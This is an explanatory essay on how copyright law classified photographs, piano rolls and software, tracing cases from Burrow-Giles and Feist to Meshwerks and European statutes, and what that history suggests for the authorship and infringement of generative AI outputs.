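# How Copyright Law Classified Cameras, Piano Rolls and Software, and What That Predicts for AI Outputs

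## What copyright law has to decide about a work made with a machine

Copyright gives the owner of a work, such as a book, song or picture, the exclusive right for a limited time to copy it, adapt it, or distribute, perform or display it in public. Anyone else needs permission or a legal exception. The first American copyright statute, passed in 1790, covered maps, charts and books, according to the House committee's notes on the present law in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Inventors have since produced machines that make or repeat such works, including the camera, the player piano and the computer. Each time, judges and legislators had to fit the machine's products into existing copyright law. Since 2022 they have had to do the same for generative AI, which turns a typed instruction, called a prompt, into text, pictures, music or code.

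In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, published an example in which its staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also included seventeen short tags for weather, lens, lighting and resolution. *Artists can copyright works made using AI as an ‘assistive tool’* (Sutton, 2025) shows the prompt next to the result. The cat mostly matches the prompt, but a human hand that nobody requested is holding the newspaper.

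A lawyer can ask several questions about that picture. Is it something copyright covers? Is it original? Who, if anyone, is its author? Does it copy someone's earlier picture? If someone holds rights in it, can that person stop others from using it, or only collect a set payment?

Whether copyright protects a work and whether the work infringes another copyright are separate questions. An AI-generated picture of a cat may have no author and still infringe the copyright in an older picture, or it may infringe nothing and be free for anyone to use. The rules for AI outputs therefore fall into protection rules, which settle whether copyright covers an output and who holds it, and copying rules, which settle whether a model or its output infringes someone else's work.

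### Works, ideas and expression

American copyright covers original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium. Congress lists eight categories, from literary works to architecture, and the House committee called the list illustrative. A picture of a cat fits easily among the pictorial works. Computer programs were harder to place, because a program is both a text that a person writes and the part of a machine that makes it work.

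That double character matters because Congress bars copyright in any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation, however the author describes it. Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives an idea. Anyone may write about a parent and a boy walking through a ruined country, but they may not reprint Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* without permission.

Copyright does not protect style. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) includes a short passage by ChatGPT-5.2 in which a woman and a boy stop at a bridge, listen, and walk on. Readers of McCarthy will recognise the manner, but no sentence comes from his novel, and the passage would ordinarily not infringe under current doctrine. Liang and Lu, who are economists, think this doctrine suits the technology badly. They propose that an output should infringe an existing work if the system could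 not have produced it without that work in its training data, whether or not the two are similar. Some imitations that copy no text would then infringe, while some close look-alikes would not, because the system could have produced them without the earlier work.

### Originality and authorship

Copyright protects only original works. The American test for originality comes from *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Feist, a publisher of regional telephone directories, had copied white-pages listings from Rural, a Kansas telephone company, after Rural refused to license them. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 matched Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect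 copying. The Court ruled for Feist because Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers was not creative enough to be original.

The originality requirement is very low, and a work need not be novel to meet it. If two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, each holds a copyright. Hard work alone does not make a work original. The Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of some lower courts that had rewarded the "sweat of the brow" that went into compiling facts. It also held that the originality requirement comes from the Constitution, which empowers Congress to give rights to "Authors" in their "Writings", so Congress cannot drop the requirement by amending the copyright statute.

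The European standard of originality was extended to works in general in a case about automated text searches. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring firm, scanned newspapers, converted the scans to text, searched the text for its clients' keywords, and printed each hit with the five words on either side. The newspaper publishers' association objected. In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that copyright applies to a subject-matter that is original in the sense of being "its author's own intellectual creation". That phrase was already in the European directives on computer programs, databases and photographs, and the court applied it to other works. The court said that single words do not qualify, and that an author creates by choosing, ordering and combining them. British courts now use this test too.

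Under both standards, a judge looks at the choices of an author, the person whom the law treats as the origin of a work and, as a rule, its first owner. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court defined the author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin", reusing a definition from *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, its 1884 decision on a photograph. American officials and courts also apply a human authorship requirement, under which copyright exists only where a human being made the expressive choices.

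The cat image fails on this point. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, by a group that represents copyright owners, lists the details that the prompt left open and Gemini supplied: the animal's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and the stray hand. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give a user enough control with the technology now generally available. The agency treated persistence as the Supreme Court had treated the telephone company's labour. Revising a prompt a hundred times is hard work, but in the agency's view it mostly gives the user more chances at a good result.

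*Prompting the E-Brushes* (Mei, 2024) argues that users who adjust, select and refine an AI output are its authors, and that the Copyright Office has mistaken a methodical tool for a random one. Mei typed "draw me an American man" into ChatGPT-4, which chose the hairstyle, clothing, background, expression and age itself. When asked for something more American, it produced a man of different age, build and race in a different composition. Mei infers that a user who arrives at a complex picture that matches a plan must have exercised a good deal of control. That is fair for people who edit by hand or build a picture in stages. For prompting alone, the experiment supports the opposite view, since a user who changes one quality and gets a new man in a new scene was not determining the details.

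Copyright protection therefore depends largely on whether an output is AI-generated or AI-assisted. It is AI-generated if the system determined the expression, and AI-assisted if a human determined enough of it to count as an author. Most real cases fall between clear examples of each, and the Copyright Office decides them one by one.

If the prompter is not the author, someone else might be. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) lists four possible answers to who owns an output: the training works' authors, the companies that built or deployed the system, the user, or nobody. It finds that no single answer fits every case. An output identical to a training picture belongs to that picture's author. If an app suggests the prompt and the user only taps a button, the developer has a better claim than the user, if anyone has one.

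A statute can also name as author someone who did not create the expression, known as a deemed author. Congress treats a company as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs. For works generated by computer without a human author, the British Parliament decided in 1988 that the author is the person who made the necessary arrangements.

### Copying

The copying questions concern somebody else's work. Lawyers distinguish a "work" from a "copy" of it. A novel is a work, while a paperback and the file on an e-reader are copies of it. Under the statute's definitions, published by govinfo, a copy is any material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A Blu-ray disc is therefore a copy of a film, even though no one can watch the film just by looking at the disc.

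To win, a copyright owner must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Someone who independently creates the same thing does not infringe. The similarity requirement causes trouble in practice. As Lee and colleagues put it, the test is qualitative and American juries usually apply it without giving reasons, so lawyers can learn little from one close case about the next.

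When researchers typed the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz into Stable Diffusion, an image generator, it returned a grainy and slightly shifted version of a photograph of her from its training set. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) points out that the most obvious resemblance between the two images, her face and hairstyle, did not come from the photographer and is not covered by the copyright. A court would have to compare what the photographer did contribute, such as framing and light. The paper treats such regurgitation as copying in the legal sense, enough to establish infringement unless the defendant has a defense such as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses.

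In *Infopaq* the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that even an eleven-word extract can be a reproduction in part if the words express the author's own intellectual creation, and it left the Danish courts to decide whether they did. In Europe, then, the originality standard determines both what copyright protects and how little copying can infringe it. Both sides agreed that Infopaq's staff could have read the papers, picked out the articles and typed up cover sheets by hand without permission. The dispute arose because Infopaq's automated process for reaching a similar result made scans, text files and printed extracts. Developers of AI models face a version of this problem, because a company that trains a model on a library copies works that a person could learn from just by reading.

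Whether an output is protected can depend on whether it copies an earlier work. American law gives no copyright in any part of an adaptation that uses an earlier work unlawfully. A user who adds real creativity to an infringing output therefore gains no copyright by it, and Lee and colleagues observe that this user has in effect worked unpaid for the owner of the older work.

### Full rights, weaker rights and set payments

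Lawmakers can give the maker of a machine-made object a right other than full copyright. A related right is weaker or shorter than copyright, and it rewards investment or effort without requiring originality. Sound recordings have one in many countries, and the European directive on copyright terms, quoted in *Infopaq*, lets member states protect photographs that are not their author's own intellectual creation. A sui generis right is a right outside copyright for one kind of object. Some commenters asked the Copyright Office for such a right in AI-generated material, perhaps with a short term. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office refused to recommend it, saying it would undermine the human authors whom the system exists to encourage.

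A compulsory licence is a statutory permission to use a work without the owner's consent in return for a set payment. The owner still receives income but cannot refuse the use. Congress adopted this arrangement for piano rolls in 1909.

### What older cases can tell a forecaster

People who cite the history of copyright in debates about AI often mix up examples that answer different questions. The camera raised the question of authorship, which was whether a picture originated with the photographer or the apparatus. Computer output raised it again from the 1960s, and a British statute answered it in 1988. Piano rolls raised the question of copying. Nobody doubted that the songs had authors, and the Supreme Court held in *White-Smith* (1908) only that a perforated roll was not a copy of a song. Programs raised the question of what counts as a work. A ruling on piano rolls is therefore little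 help in deciding who owns the cat picture, though it may bear on whether a model that can reproduce a photograph is a copy of it.

Some old decisions help predict how courts will treat AI outputs because they are still binding law. *Feist* binds every American court on originality, and *Infopaq* binds the national courts of the European Union. Predictions based on such rulings are the safest, but only within one jurisdiction and while the rule stands. Congress discarded the reasoning of *White-Smith* in 1976, and a ruling that a legislature can undo is a weaker basis for prediction than a constitutional holding.

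More often judges and officials use the old case as an analogy. The Copyright Office did so in a passage of its 2025 report, quoted in Digital Camera World's *Can you copyright generative AI?*, about a defendant in the 1880s who argued that photographs lacked human authorship because a machine produced them. The argument failed, which seems to favor people who prompt. But the agency's March 2023 guidance had compared the prompter to a client who commissions a painter, and a client is not the author of the painting. A judge's choice of comparison can decide the case and is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues warn courts against metaphors for this reason. "Collage", for example, misdescribes image generators, which do not cut up stored pictures and paste the pieces together.

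Old episodes are also evidence of how interests and institutions behave, including who lobbies, who pays, whether courts or legislatures move first, and how long it takes. The House committee of 1976 wrote that electronic music, filmstrips and computer programs had come under copyright from the outset, as extensions of subject matter that Congress already meant to protect, while photographs, sound recordings and motion pictures had needed a statute. The Copyright Office expects AI to need no new statute. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) describes existing principles as flexible enough to apply to AI, as they were for earlier innovations.

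Four or five episodes are thin evidence for any of this. They differ in industry, country, decade and machine, so several explanations fit all of them. They are also not independent, because the people who decided the later ones knew about the earlier ones. The sample also favors technologies that caused disputes, such as the piano roll, which led to a Supreme Court case, over those like the filmstrip, which left little record.

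## Photographs in the United States, 1865 to 2008

Photography became public in 1839, but American copyright law had no category for it for the next quarter century. Photographers in many districts could claim copyright only by registering their pictures as prints, according to Past Is Present's *copyright and the beginnings of photography*. A federal court in New York rejected that approach in *Wood v. Abbott* (1866), holding that a photograph was not a print, cut or engraving under the 1831 copyright statute.

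In 1865 Congress extended copyright to "photographs and the negatives thereof" on the same terms as prints and engravings. A Senate committee reported the bill on February 22, the Senate passed it the same day, the House passed it on March 2, and President Lincoln signed it on March 3. Mostly IP History's *The Forgotten Origins of Copyright for Photographs* (2017) describes an earlier bill, which Thomas Jenckes introduced in the House in 1864 and the House never printed. Historians used to think the idea came almost from nowhere. Jenckes proposed 28 years of protection, a register of photographs at each district court, and a penalty of $100 for each offence. Anyone could still have made their own picture of the same scene.

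Jenckes wrote of the "author" of a photograph, and Congress used the same word in 1865 without defining it. In 1884 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a photograph could have an author.

### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Oscar Wilde, on tour in the United States, sat for Napoleon Sarony at Sarony's celebrity portrait studio in Union Square, New York. According to Farley's *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography*, Sarony took 27 pictures that day and registered 11. In number 18 Wilde sits on a draped settee in a velvet suit, knee breeches and silk stockings, with his head on one hand and a book in the other. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied it, and the copy appeared in an advertisement for men's hats.

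Sarony sued the company and won $610, less than a cent a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884) lists $600 for the printing plates and the 85,000 copies the company had sold or put on sale, and $10 for copies still in its possession.

The company did not deny copying. It objected that the notice on the card, "Copyright, 1882, by N. Sarony", gave only an initial for the first name, but no judge accepted this objection. Its main defense was constitutional. Congress may grant copyright only to "authors" for their "writings", and the company argued that Sarony was not an author and that his picture was not a writing.

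The trial judge, Alfred Coxe of the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, avoided the constitutional question. In *Sarony v. Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co.* (1883), he wrote that a judge should strike down an Act of Congress only when convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it is invalid. He was not convinced, so he upheld the Act.

The company's lawyers argued before the Supreme Court that a painter or engraver puts his own conception into a picture, while a photographer uses a machine to reproduce the features of something that already exists. They said that someone might deserve a patent for the chemicals or the apparatus, but that the rest was manual work whose highest merit was accuracy.

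The law reporter who published Coxe's ruling added a longer version of this argument, made in France by a government lawyer named Thomas who opposed copyright in photographs. Thomas said that a painter keeps correcting the picture until the last moment, while a photographer does all the thinking before the exposure. Once the apparatus is in place, he argued, light makes the picture, and the photographer could walk away without affecting the result. The Copyright Office's objection to prompts is similar, that the user makes a request and the system determines the details.

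In the Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Samuel Miller interpreted the Constitution's word "writings" by looking at early copyright statutes, which covered maps and charts from 1790 and engravings and other prints from 1802. Many of the legislators who passed them had helped draft the Constitution, so Miller took their practice as nearly conclusive proof that "writings" included more than text. He thought Congress had probably left photographs off the 1802 list because photography did not yet exist.

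Justice Miller answered the argument that photography is merely mechanical with the trial court's findings of fact. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted, all from his own mental conception. This made the picture an original work and Sarony its author.

Miller wrote that the company's description of photography might be true of "the ordinary production of a photograph", and that in that case copyright would give no protection. He then added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." The Court held that Congress may grant copyright in a photograph so far as it represents the author's original intellectual conception. It left open whether a photographer who arranged nothing was also an author, though Miller's remark hinted that the answer was no.

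He also required photographers who sued to prove originality in court if the other side disputed it. His reason was that patent officials check an invention for novelty before they grant a patent, whereas a copyright claimant in 1884 only had to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress.

Miller drew support from *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English case from the year before. The owners of a London studio had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team and then registered themselves as the authors. The judges held that the employee was the author. One of them, Brett, described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who puts the sitters in position and arranges the place.

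Sarony fits that description less well than Miller assumed. Farley points out that Sarony employed a cameraman, Benjamin Richardson, to work the camera. Nothing shows that Sarony directed Richardson's technical choices. Resting his head on his hand was Wilde's signature pose, and Wilde was careful about his image. The list of Sarony's contributions that persuaded the Court also appears in Sarony's brief. Miller did not mention the moment of exposure, the retouching at which Sarony excelled, or the choice of shots.

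Farley attributes the omission to the courts' use of photographs as evidence. Judges admitted photographs because they took them for unaltered records of a scene. If authorship lay entirely in what Sarony did before the shutter opened, courts could still treat photographs as unaltered records and keep admitting them. The explanation is plausible, though Miller never mentioned evidence law.

### From staging to almost any choice

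Miller's reasoning, applied strictly, would have denied copyright to snapshots. But Farley finds that later courts always identified an author, often by repeating Miller's list almost word for word, even when it fit awkwardly.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes supplied a looser test in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903). The case concerned three colour lithographs advertising a circus, which showed a ballet, a family performing on bicycles, and men and women whitened to look like statues. Another printer had copied them at a smaller size, and the lower courts had refused protection because the pictures were only advertisements. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the opinion in full.

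Holmes disagreed. He wrote that even a picture drawn from life is "the personal reaction of an individual upon nature", and that personality is always unique, down to a person's handwriting. Others may draw the same face, but they may not copy the drawing. He also warned judges against ruling on artistic worth, since they might have denied protection to Goya or Manet on first seeing their work. Two justices dissented because they did not think the Constitution allowed copyright in a mere circus advertisement.

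A designer had drawn the posters by hand, so Holmes did not have to consider the role of a machine, but his reasoning still mattered for photographs. Miller had relied on a composition that Sarony planned and built, while Holmes required only some trace of the person who made the picture, which almost any picture has.

In *Jewelers' Circular Pub. Co. v. Keystone Pub. Co.* (1921), Learned Hand, then a trial judge on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, applied the idea to photography. The plaintiff published a directory of jewellers' trade-marks, and the defendant had copied its illustrations. A draftsman, Miss Clark, had drawn some of them. Others came from pictures that the trade-mark owners had sent in, which could be photographed directly onto printing blocks.

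Hand acknowledged that *Burrow-Giles* had left copyright in some photographs in doubt, but he thought *Bleistein* had removed the doubt. Even the simplest photograph, he wrote, shows the maker's "personal influence", and every one differs a little from every other. Congress had also listed photographs in the copyright statute of 1909 without asking how much personality went into them. He thought it "overstrained" to suggest that the Constitution might exclude some photographs. Miller had wanted proof from each photographer who sued, but Hand's view left them with hardly anything to prove.

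The film of President Kennedy's assassination shows how far this protection reached. Abraham Zapruder, a bystander with a home movie camera, recorded the shooting in Dallas in 1963 and sold the film to *Life* magazine. Josiah Thompson, who thought the government's investigation was incomplete, wrote a book about the killing, and *Life*'s owner sued. Quimbee's *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* gives these facts. Zapruder's contribution was his choice of camera, position and time, since he did not pose or light the motorcade or draw out anyone's expression.

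In 1968 a federal court in New York treated the Zapruder film of President Kennedy's assassination as copyrighted, and the defendants won only because their use was fair. According to Internet Cases' *Copyright and the JFK Assassination*, the judge stressed the public's interest in full information about the killing. He thought people bought Josiah Thompson's book for its theory and not for the pictures, and he saw little or no harm to the copyright owner.

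In 1992 the federal appeals court in New York listed posing, lighting, angle, the choice of film and camera, and "almost any other variant involved" as sources of originality in a photograph. Adian (2022) concludes in *Merging Photography's Copyright* that the lower courts' reading of *Burrow-Giles* has made nearly every litigated photograph copyrightable.

### Exact copies

Copyright protection for photographs widened, but it had a limit, which became firmer after *Feist* set a minimum of creativity in 1991. A photograph that adds nothing to the existing picture it reproduces does not meet that minimum.

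The Bridgeman Art Library sued the Corel Corporation for copying its colour transparencies of paintings whose copyright had expired. In *The Bridgeman Art Library, Ltd. v. Corel Corporation* (1999), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled against the library. Its photographers had used colour bars to match each painting as exactly as they could. Kaplan accepted that this took skill and effort but found "no spark of originality" in it. The library argued that photography is harder than photocopying and that a transparency is a different medium from a painting. Kaplan thought neither point mattered when the aim was an exact likeness.

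Kaplan wrote that probably the overwhelming majority of photographs are original enough for copyright, and that the Supreme Court had rejected Hand's view. The two judges reached opposite conclusions about much the same kind of object, a photographic reproduction of a flat picture. Kaplan's ruling does not bind other courts, but appeals judges in Denver relied on it nine years later.

Meshwerks v. Toyota was about computer models of cars. Toyota wanted digital vehicles for its 2004 advertising so that its agency could change a car's colour or background without a new photo shoot. A subcontractor, Meshwerks, covered each vehicle with a grid of tape, used a mechanical arm to measure the points where the lines crossed, and fed the measurements into software that joined them into a wire frame. Its staff then adjusted the lines by hand for 80 to 100 hours per vehicle. By the company's account,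 about 90 percent of the data points in each finished model came from this handwork. Wheels, headlights and door handles were too hard to measure, so the modellers recreated them from photographs. Meshwerks said it had sold the models for use in one television commercial, and it sued when Toyota and the agency used them elsewhere.

In the Tenth Circuit's *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* (2008), Judge Neil Gorsuch, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote a unanimous opinion that took its rule from photography. Wilde's face did not originate with Sarony, so Sarony's copyright covered only what he had added, such as pose, background and lighting. Meshwerks had added nothing of that sort, because its models had no colour, shading, setting or chosen angle, and the shape of the cars came from Toyota's designers. Other contractors applied colour and lighting later, and the court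 did not rule on their work.

Gorsuch also relied on the company's purpose. Under the purchase order, Meshwerks was to "digitize and model" the vehicles, and its own staff described the goal as realism. He wrote that someone who sets out to copy is much more likely to end up with a copy. He also rejected reading Hand's remark to mean that every photograph automatically qualifies for copyright.

Patry (2008), a copyright scholar whose treatise Gorsuch cited, called the opinion persuasive but still had doubts about the result. His doubts are reasonable, because making a flat drawing of a car look solid takes judgement, and the modellers moved points around until the result looked convincing. Gorsuch answered that judges look at the finished product and not at the process, so even creative labour does not make the product copyrightable if it shows only the car. The decision binds federal trial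 courts in Colorado, where Jason Allen sued over a picture he had made with an AI image generator, a tool he compared to a camera.

### Control and the lucky snapshot

Courts recognised copyright in both Sarony's portrait of Wilde and Zapruder's film, although Sarony could shape nearly everything in the frame in his studio and Zapruder could not have known what he was about to record. The portrait and Brett's "effective cause" support the usual reading of this history, that judges gave photographers copyright because photographers controlled the picture, but the film does not.

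Judges and treatise writers have openly accepted that luck does not rule out copyright. Kaplan quoted a British textbook's view that a photographer can be original by being at the right place at the right time, such as at a battle between an elephant and a tiger. Gorsuch counted Meshwerks' intentions against it but added that an "accidental or spontaneous artist" does not lose copyright for lack of a plan.

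The people with the most control over detail also lost their copyright claims. Bridgeman's photographers matched the colours of paintings against a standard, and the Meshwerks modellers placed lines by hand for weeks. They used that control to make their work match someone else's exactly. A tourist's crooked photograph of one of those paintings in a crowded gallery would have had a better claim to copyright than Bridgeman's transparency.

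A photographer's control over a picture does seem to affect how much the copyright covers. Gorsuch discussed a case about one photographer's advertising pictures of a vodka bottle. An appeals court in California held that the pictures could be copyrighted because of their lighting, shading and angle. When the case came back, the same court held that the vodka company's later photographs, which used other angles and lighting, did not infringe. The photographer's protection was "thin" and perhaps prevented only exact duplication. Sarony's copyright protected more of his picture because he had arranged the sitter, the costume and the furniture.

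It can be hard to say what belongs to the photographer in a lucky snapshot. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Roy Exp. Co. Establishment of Vaduz, Liech. v. CBS, Inc*, a summary of a 1982 appeal over Charlie Chaplin's films, records that the judges refused to create a free-speech exception separate from fair use. They allowed that the Zapruder film might be a rare work for which the argument for an exception was stronger. People can describe most events without copying a particular photograph of them, but the event in the Zapruder film is hard to separate from the film itself.

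The cases are better described as requiring the photographer to make at least one choice that shows in the picture and did not come from somebody else's work. That requirement is much weaker than control. Courts have mostly dealt with a person holding a camera, so it is unclear how weak the requirement is. Farley names surveillance cameras and satellite images as problems that *Burrow-Giles* does little to solve.

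### The market for portraits

Farley doubts that the authorship theory determined the result. Farley argues that the money at stake made the Court's decision for Sarony "all but a foregone conclusion", and that the interesting question is how the justices justified it.

Daguerreotypes, the early photographs on metal plates, were single objects that nobody could copy well, and their makers had no use for copyright. Photographs printed from negatives changed that. New York City had 77 portrait studios within ten years of photography's invention. Small card portraits of actors, politicians and royalty became a craze after 1854, and Sarony alone reportedly made 40,000 celebrity portraits. The demand also attracted pirates. American photographers began to claim copyright only in the 1860s, the decade in which Congress extended copyright to photographs.

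Farley also notes that England and France, with similar industries, reached the same outcome by very different reasoning. This is probably the best evidence for the commercial reading, because if three legal systems with different theories of authorship all protect the photographer, the theory may have little influence on the outcome. The Supreme Court came close to conceding this in *Goldstein v. California* (1973), when it observed that Congress's choice of what to protect depends partly on a product's commercial importance.

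Lithographers also had financial interests to protect, as did the newspapers and magazines that wanted to print photographs. According to *Photography VS the Press*, publishers responded to the photographers' early court victories by lobbying for an amendment to the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1895.

Five years before the Wilde case, Miller wrote the opinion in the *Trade-Mark Cases*, in which the Court struck down a federal statute protecting trade-marks. Businesses valued their marks, but Miller held that a mark need not come from any creative thought, so the Constitution's clause on authors and writings gave Congress no power over it. Photographers could meet that objection because Sarony had described how he arranged the draperies and light.

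Demand explains the early part of this history better than the later part. It accounts for the date of the 1865 Act and makes the Court's sympathy for Sarony unsurprising. It does not explain why Bridgeman and Meshwerks lost, since both had paying customers and competitors eager to copy their work. In a brief supporting Bridgeman, the Wallace Collection, a London museum, warned that public collections would lose the fees they charged for reproductions. Kaplan replied that the museum should take that complaint to Parliament.

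## Photographs in Europe and the weaker right for ordinary pictures

In the 1860s and 1870s European lawmakers faced the same complaints about pirated portraits but classified photographs differently. French judges treated them as drawings, the British Parliament listed them with paintings, and German legislators wrote a separate statute that protected them for a much shorter term.

### The portraits of Cavour and Palmerston

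In 1861 the Paris photographers Mayer and Pierson took several competitors to court for copying and selling their portraits of Count Cavour, the Italian statesman, and Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister. French copyright rested on a 1793 statute that protected writers, composers, painters and draughtsmen. Copying a protected work was a crime, so a criminal court had to decide whether the statute covered photographs. Santini de Riols reprints the judgments in *La photographie devant les tribunaux*.

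The trial judges ruled against the photographers on 9 January 1862, reasoning that photography neither invents nor creates and that a photographer slavishly reproduces whatever stands before the lens. They compared it to casting, which French courts had already refused to protect. Rideau's *Nineteenth Century Controversies Relating to the Protection of Artistic Property in France* describes an 1834 ruling that denied protection to Napoleon's death mask because his doctor had only taken a cast of the face. The 1862 judges also reasoned that because Daguerre had sold his process to the state, both the process and the pictures made with it belonged to the public.

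Three months later the Paris appeal court reversed the decision. It held only that some photographs are artistic, because the operator's thought, taste and intelligence can shape them to a certain degree. The judges mentioned viewpoint, light and shade in landscapes, and pose, costume and accessories in portraits, and wrote that such choices put the imprint of the photographer's personality on the work. Sarony's lawyers offered the American courts a very similar list twenty years later. The Paris court ordered one defendant, Betbeder, to pay damages even though he had altered some accessories in the Cavour portrait.

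Hérold, the copyists' lawyer, appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court. He argued that every photograph involves pose, costume and lighting, so if these were the test, either all photographs were works of art or none were. He thought none were, and that photographers who needed more protection should ask for a new statute. He also read out a declaration signed by Ingres, Flandrin and other eminent artists, which described photography as a series of manual operations whose results could never rank with works of intelligence and artistic study.

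Opposing him, Rendu argued that a machine's work is uniform, whereas different photographers using the same apparatus on the same sitter produce very different portraits. He called the sun the photographer's "docile and splendid collaborator". He was also surprised that some of the signatories were painters who had reproduced his clients' photographic portraits. These painters had a practical interest in the case, since they would need permission to work from photographs if the photographers won. Other signatories probably cared more about rank. In a passage quoted in the Luxembourg magazine forum (2011), the poet Charles Baudelaire had called photography the refuge of failed painters who were too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies.

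The Cour de cassation rejected the appeal on 28 November 1862 without deciding whether photography was an art. The statute did not define art, so the court left each case to the trial judges. In 1864 Mayer and Pierson were before the same court again, over portraits of Napoleon III and the Duke of Morny. The Paris appeal judges had classed photographs in general as drawings, and the Cour de cassation let that stand too. Hérold had argued that the law must cover every photograph or none, and the Paris judges' ruling covered them all. Photographs that qualified for protection received the full term, the author's life plus ten years, or plus fifty from 1866.

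### An act for paintings, drawings and photographs

In Britain, photographers gained copyright through a campaign run mainly for painters. The preamble in vLex's *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* states that creators of paintings, drawings and photographs previously had no copyright in them. Deazley's (2008) *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* traces the Act to the Society of Arts, whose committee had grouped photographers with engravers and cast makers as producers of "more imitative" works but still proposed the same term for them as for painters.

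A Mr Lewis objected in the House of Commons that photography "was not a fine art, but a mechanical process". The Solicitor General, Roundell Palmer, largely agreed, but he argued for protection because photographers had travelled to the Crimea, Syria and Egypt at great expense, and others should not be free to copy their pictures as soon as they came home. In the Lords, Earl Stanhope wondered how anyone could enforce the right when two people might photograph the Colosseum from the same spot. The Lord Chancellor replied that two photographs would hardly ever match in light and position.

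Palmer had based his argument on investment, the usual reason for a related right, but Parliament gave photographers the same copyright as painters, for life plus seven years. It also required the work to be "original", though Deazley shows that this word had little to do with creativity. Supporters of the requirement wanted to stop painters from selling a picture and then devaluing it by selling more versions of it.

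Judges then had to work out what made a photograph original. In 1869, Justice Blackburn considered a photograph of an engraving. Cooper (2018), in *Commentary on Graves’ Case*, calls his remarks on originality "brief and elusive". He reasoned that all photographs are copies of some object, and he was willing to treat this one as original. A century and a half later, the European Union legislated against that result for photographs of old works of art.

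Under the Act, anyone who sold a negative could also lose the copyright. According to the text reprinted in Christian's *Law For Photographers*, the seller kept the copyright only if the buyer signed an agreement to that effect, and the buyer acquired it only if the seller signed one. If neither signed, nobody held the copyright. When a customer commissioned the photograph, the copyright went to the customer.

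### Who took the cricketers' photograph?

Claimants under the 1862 Act had to register the author's name, and in a large studio it was not obvious who the author was. The owners paid for the premises and plates, a manager might arrange the sitting, and an employee worked the camera. In *Nottage v. Jackson*, the cricket-team case that Miller cited, Nottage and Kinnaird, who traded as the London Stereoscopic Company, had registered themselves. The New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* reports that the trial judge, Mr Justice Field, held that the author was the man who took the negative, so the company lost to the photographer accused of pirating the picture. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in August 1883.

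On appeal, Brett relied on his "effective cause" test and Cotton spoke of an "inventive or master mind", so the judges gave no simple rule based on who operated the camera. If a manager had posed the team and the employee had only exposed the plate, Brett's test would probably have made the manager the author.

The decision seems to depart from older English cases. Balganesh (2017), in *Causing Copyright*, finds that courts usually treated the person who conceived a project as its author even when others carried it out, as with a collection of coal statistics that clerks had helped compile. But the decision is consistent with *Shepherd v. Conquest* (1856), in which the owners of a theatre did not gain authorship of a play they had commissioned because they had only suggested the subject. Nottage and Kinnaird were in much the same position, having sent a man to photograph a team. On this reading,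 the decision supports the Copyright Office's comparison of a prompter to a client.

Parliament removed the difficulty in 1911 by defining authorship without regard to who had made the choices. Section 21 of the new statute, printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Copyright Act, 1911* (1911), provided that whoever owned the negative when it was made "shall be deemed to be the author of the work", an early use of a deemed author. The owner could be a company, or someone who had never seen the sitter. If one amateur borrowed another's plate, the lender was the author. Courts could usually settle authorship by finding out who had bought the materials, and a studio no longer risked losing its case by registering the wrong person.

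The person the law deemed the author did not always own the copyright. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, a customer who ordered and paid for a photograph was the copyright's first owner. The legal author, the copyright owner and the person who composed the picture could therefore be three different people.

Parliament also replaced life plus seven years with a flat fifty years from the making of the negative, while most other works received life plus fifty. A photographer who died a year after taking a picture gained 42 years of protection, while one who lived another fifty lost seven. The 1956 Act still treated an owner as the author, now the owner of the film or other material. Parliament ended this in 1988, when it made the creator the author of a photograph. The 1988 Act also introduced a deemed author for computer-generated works.

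### Five years for German photographs

German legislators gave photographers a right without calling them authors. Three statutes, dated on consecutive days in January 1876, separately covered works of visual art, photographs and industrial designs. A painter received copyright for life plus thirty years. The *Verfertiger*, or maker, of a photograph received five years of protection from the end of the year of publication, or from the end of the year the negative was made if the photograph went unpublished.

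The photographer's right was narrow as well as short. It covered only mechanical copying, so a painter could copy a photograph by hand and hold copyright in the painting. German painters kept the freedom that some of the French signatories stood to lose. Manufacturers could use photographs on industrial goods without permission. If a published print did not show the year and the name and place of the maker or publisher, the maker lost protection. The right in a commissioned portrait passed to the customer.

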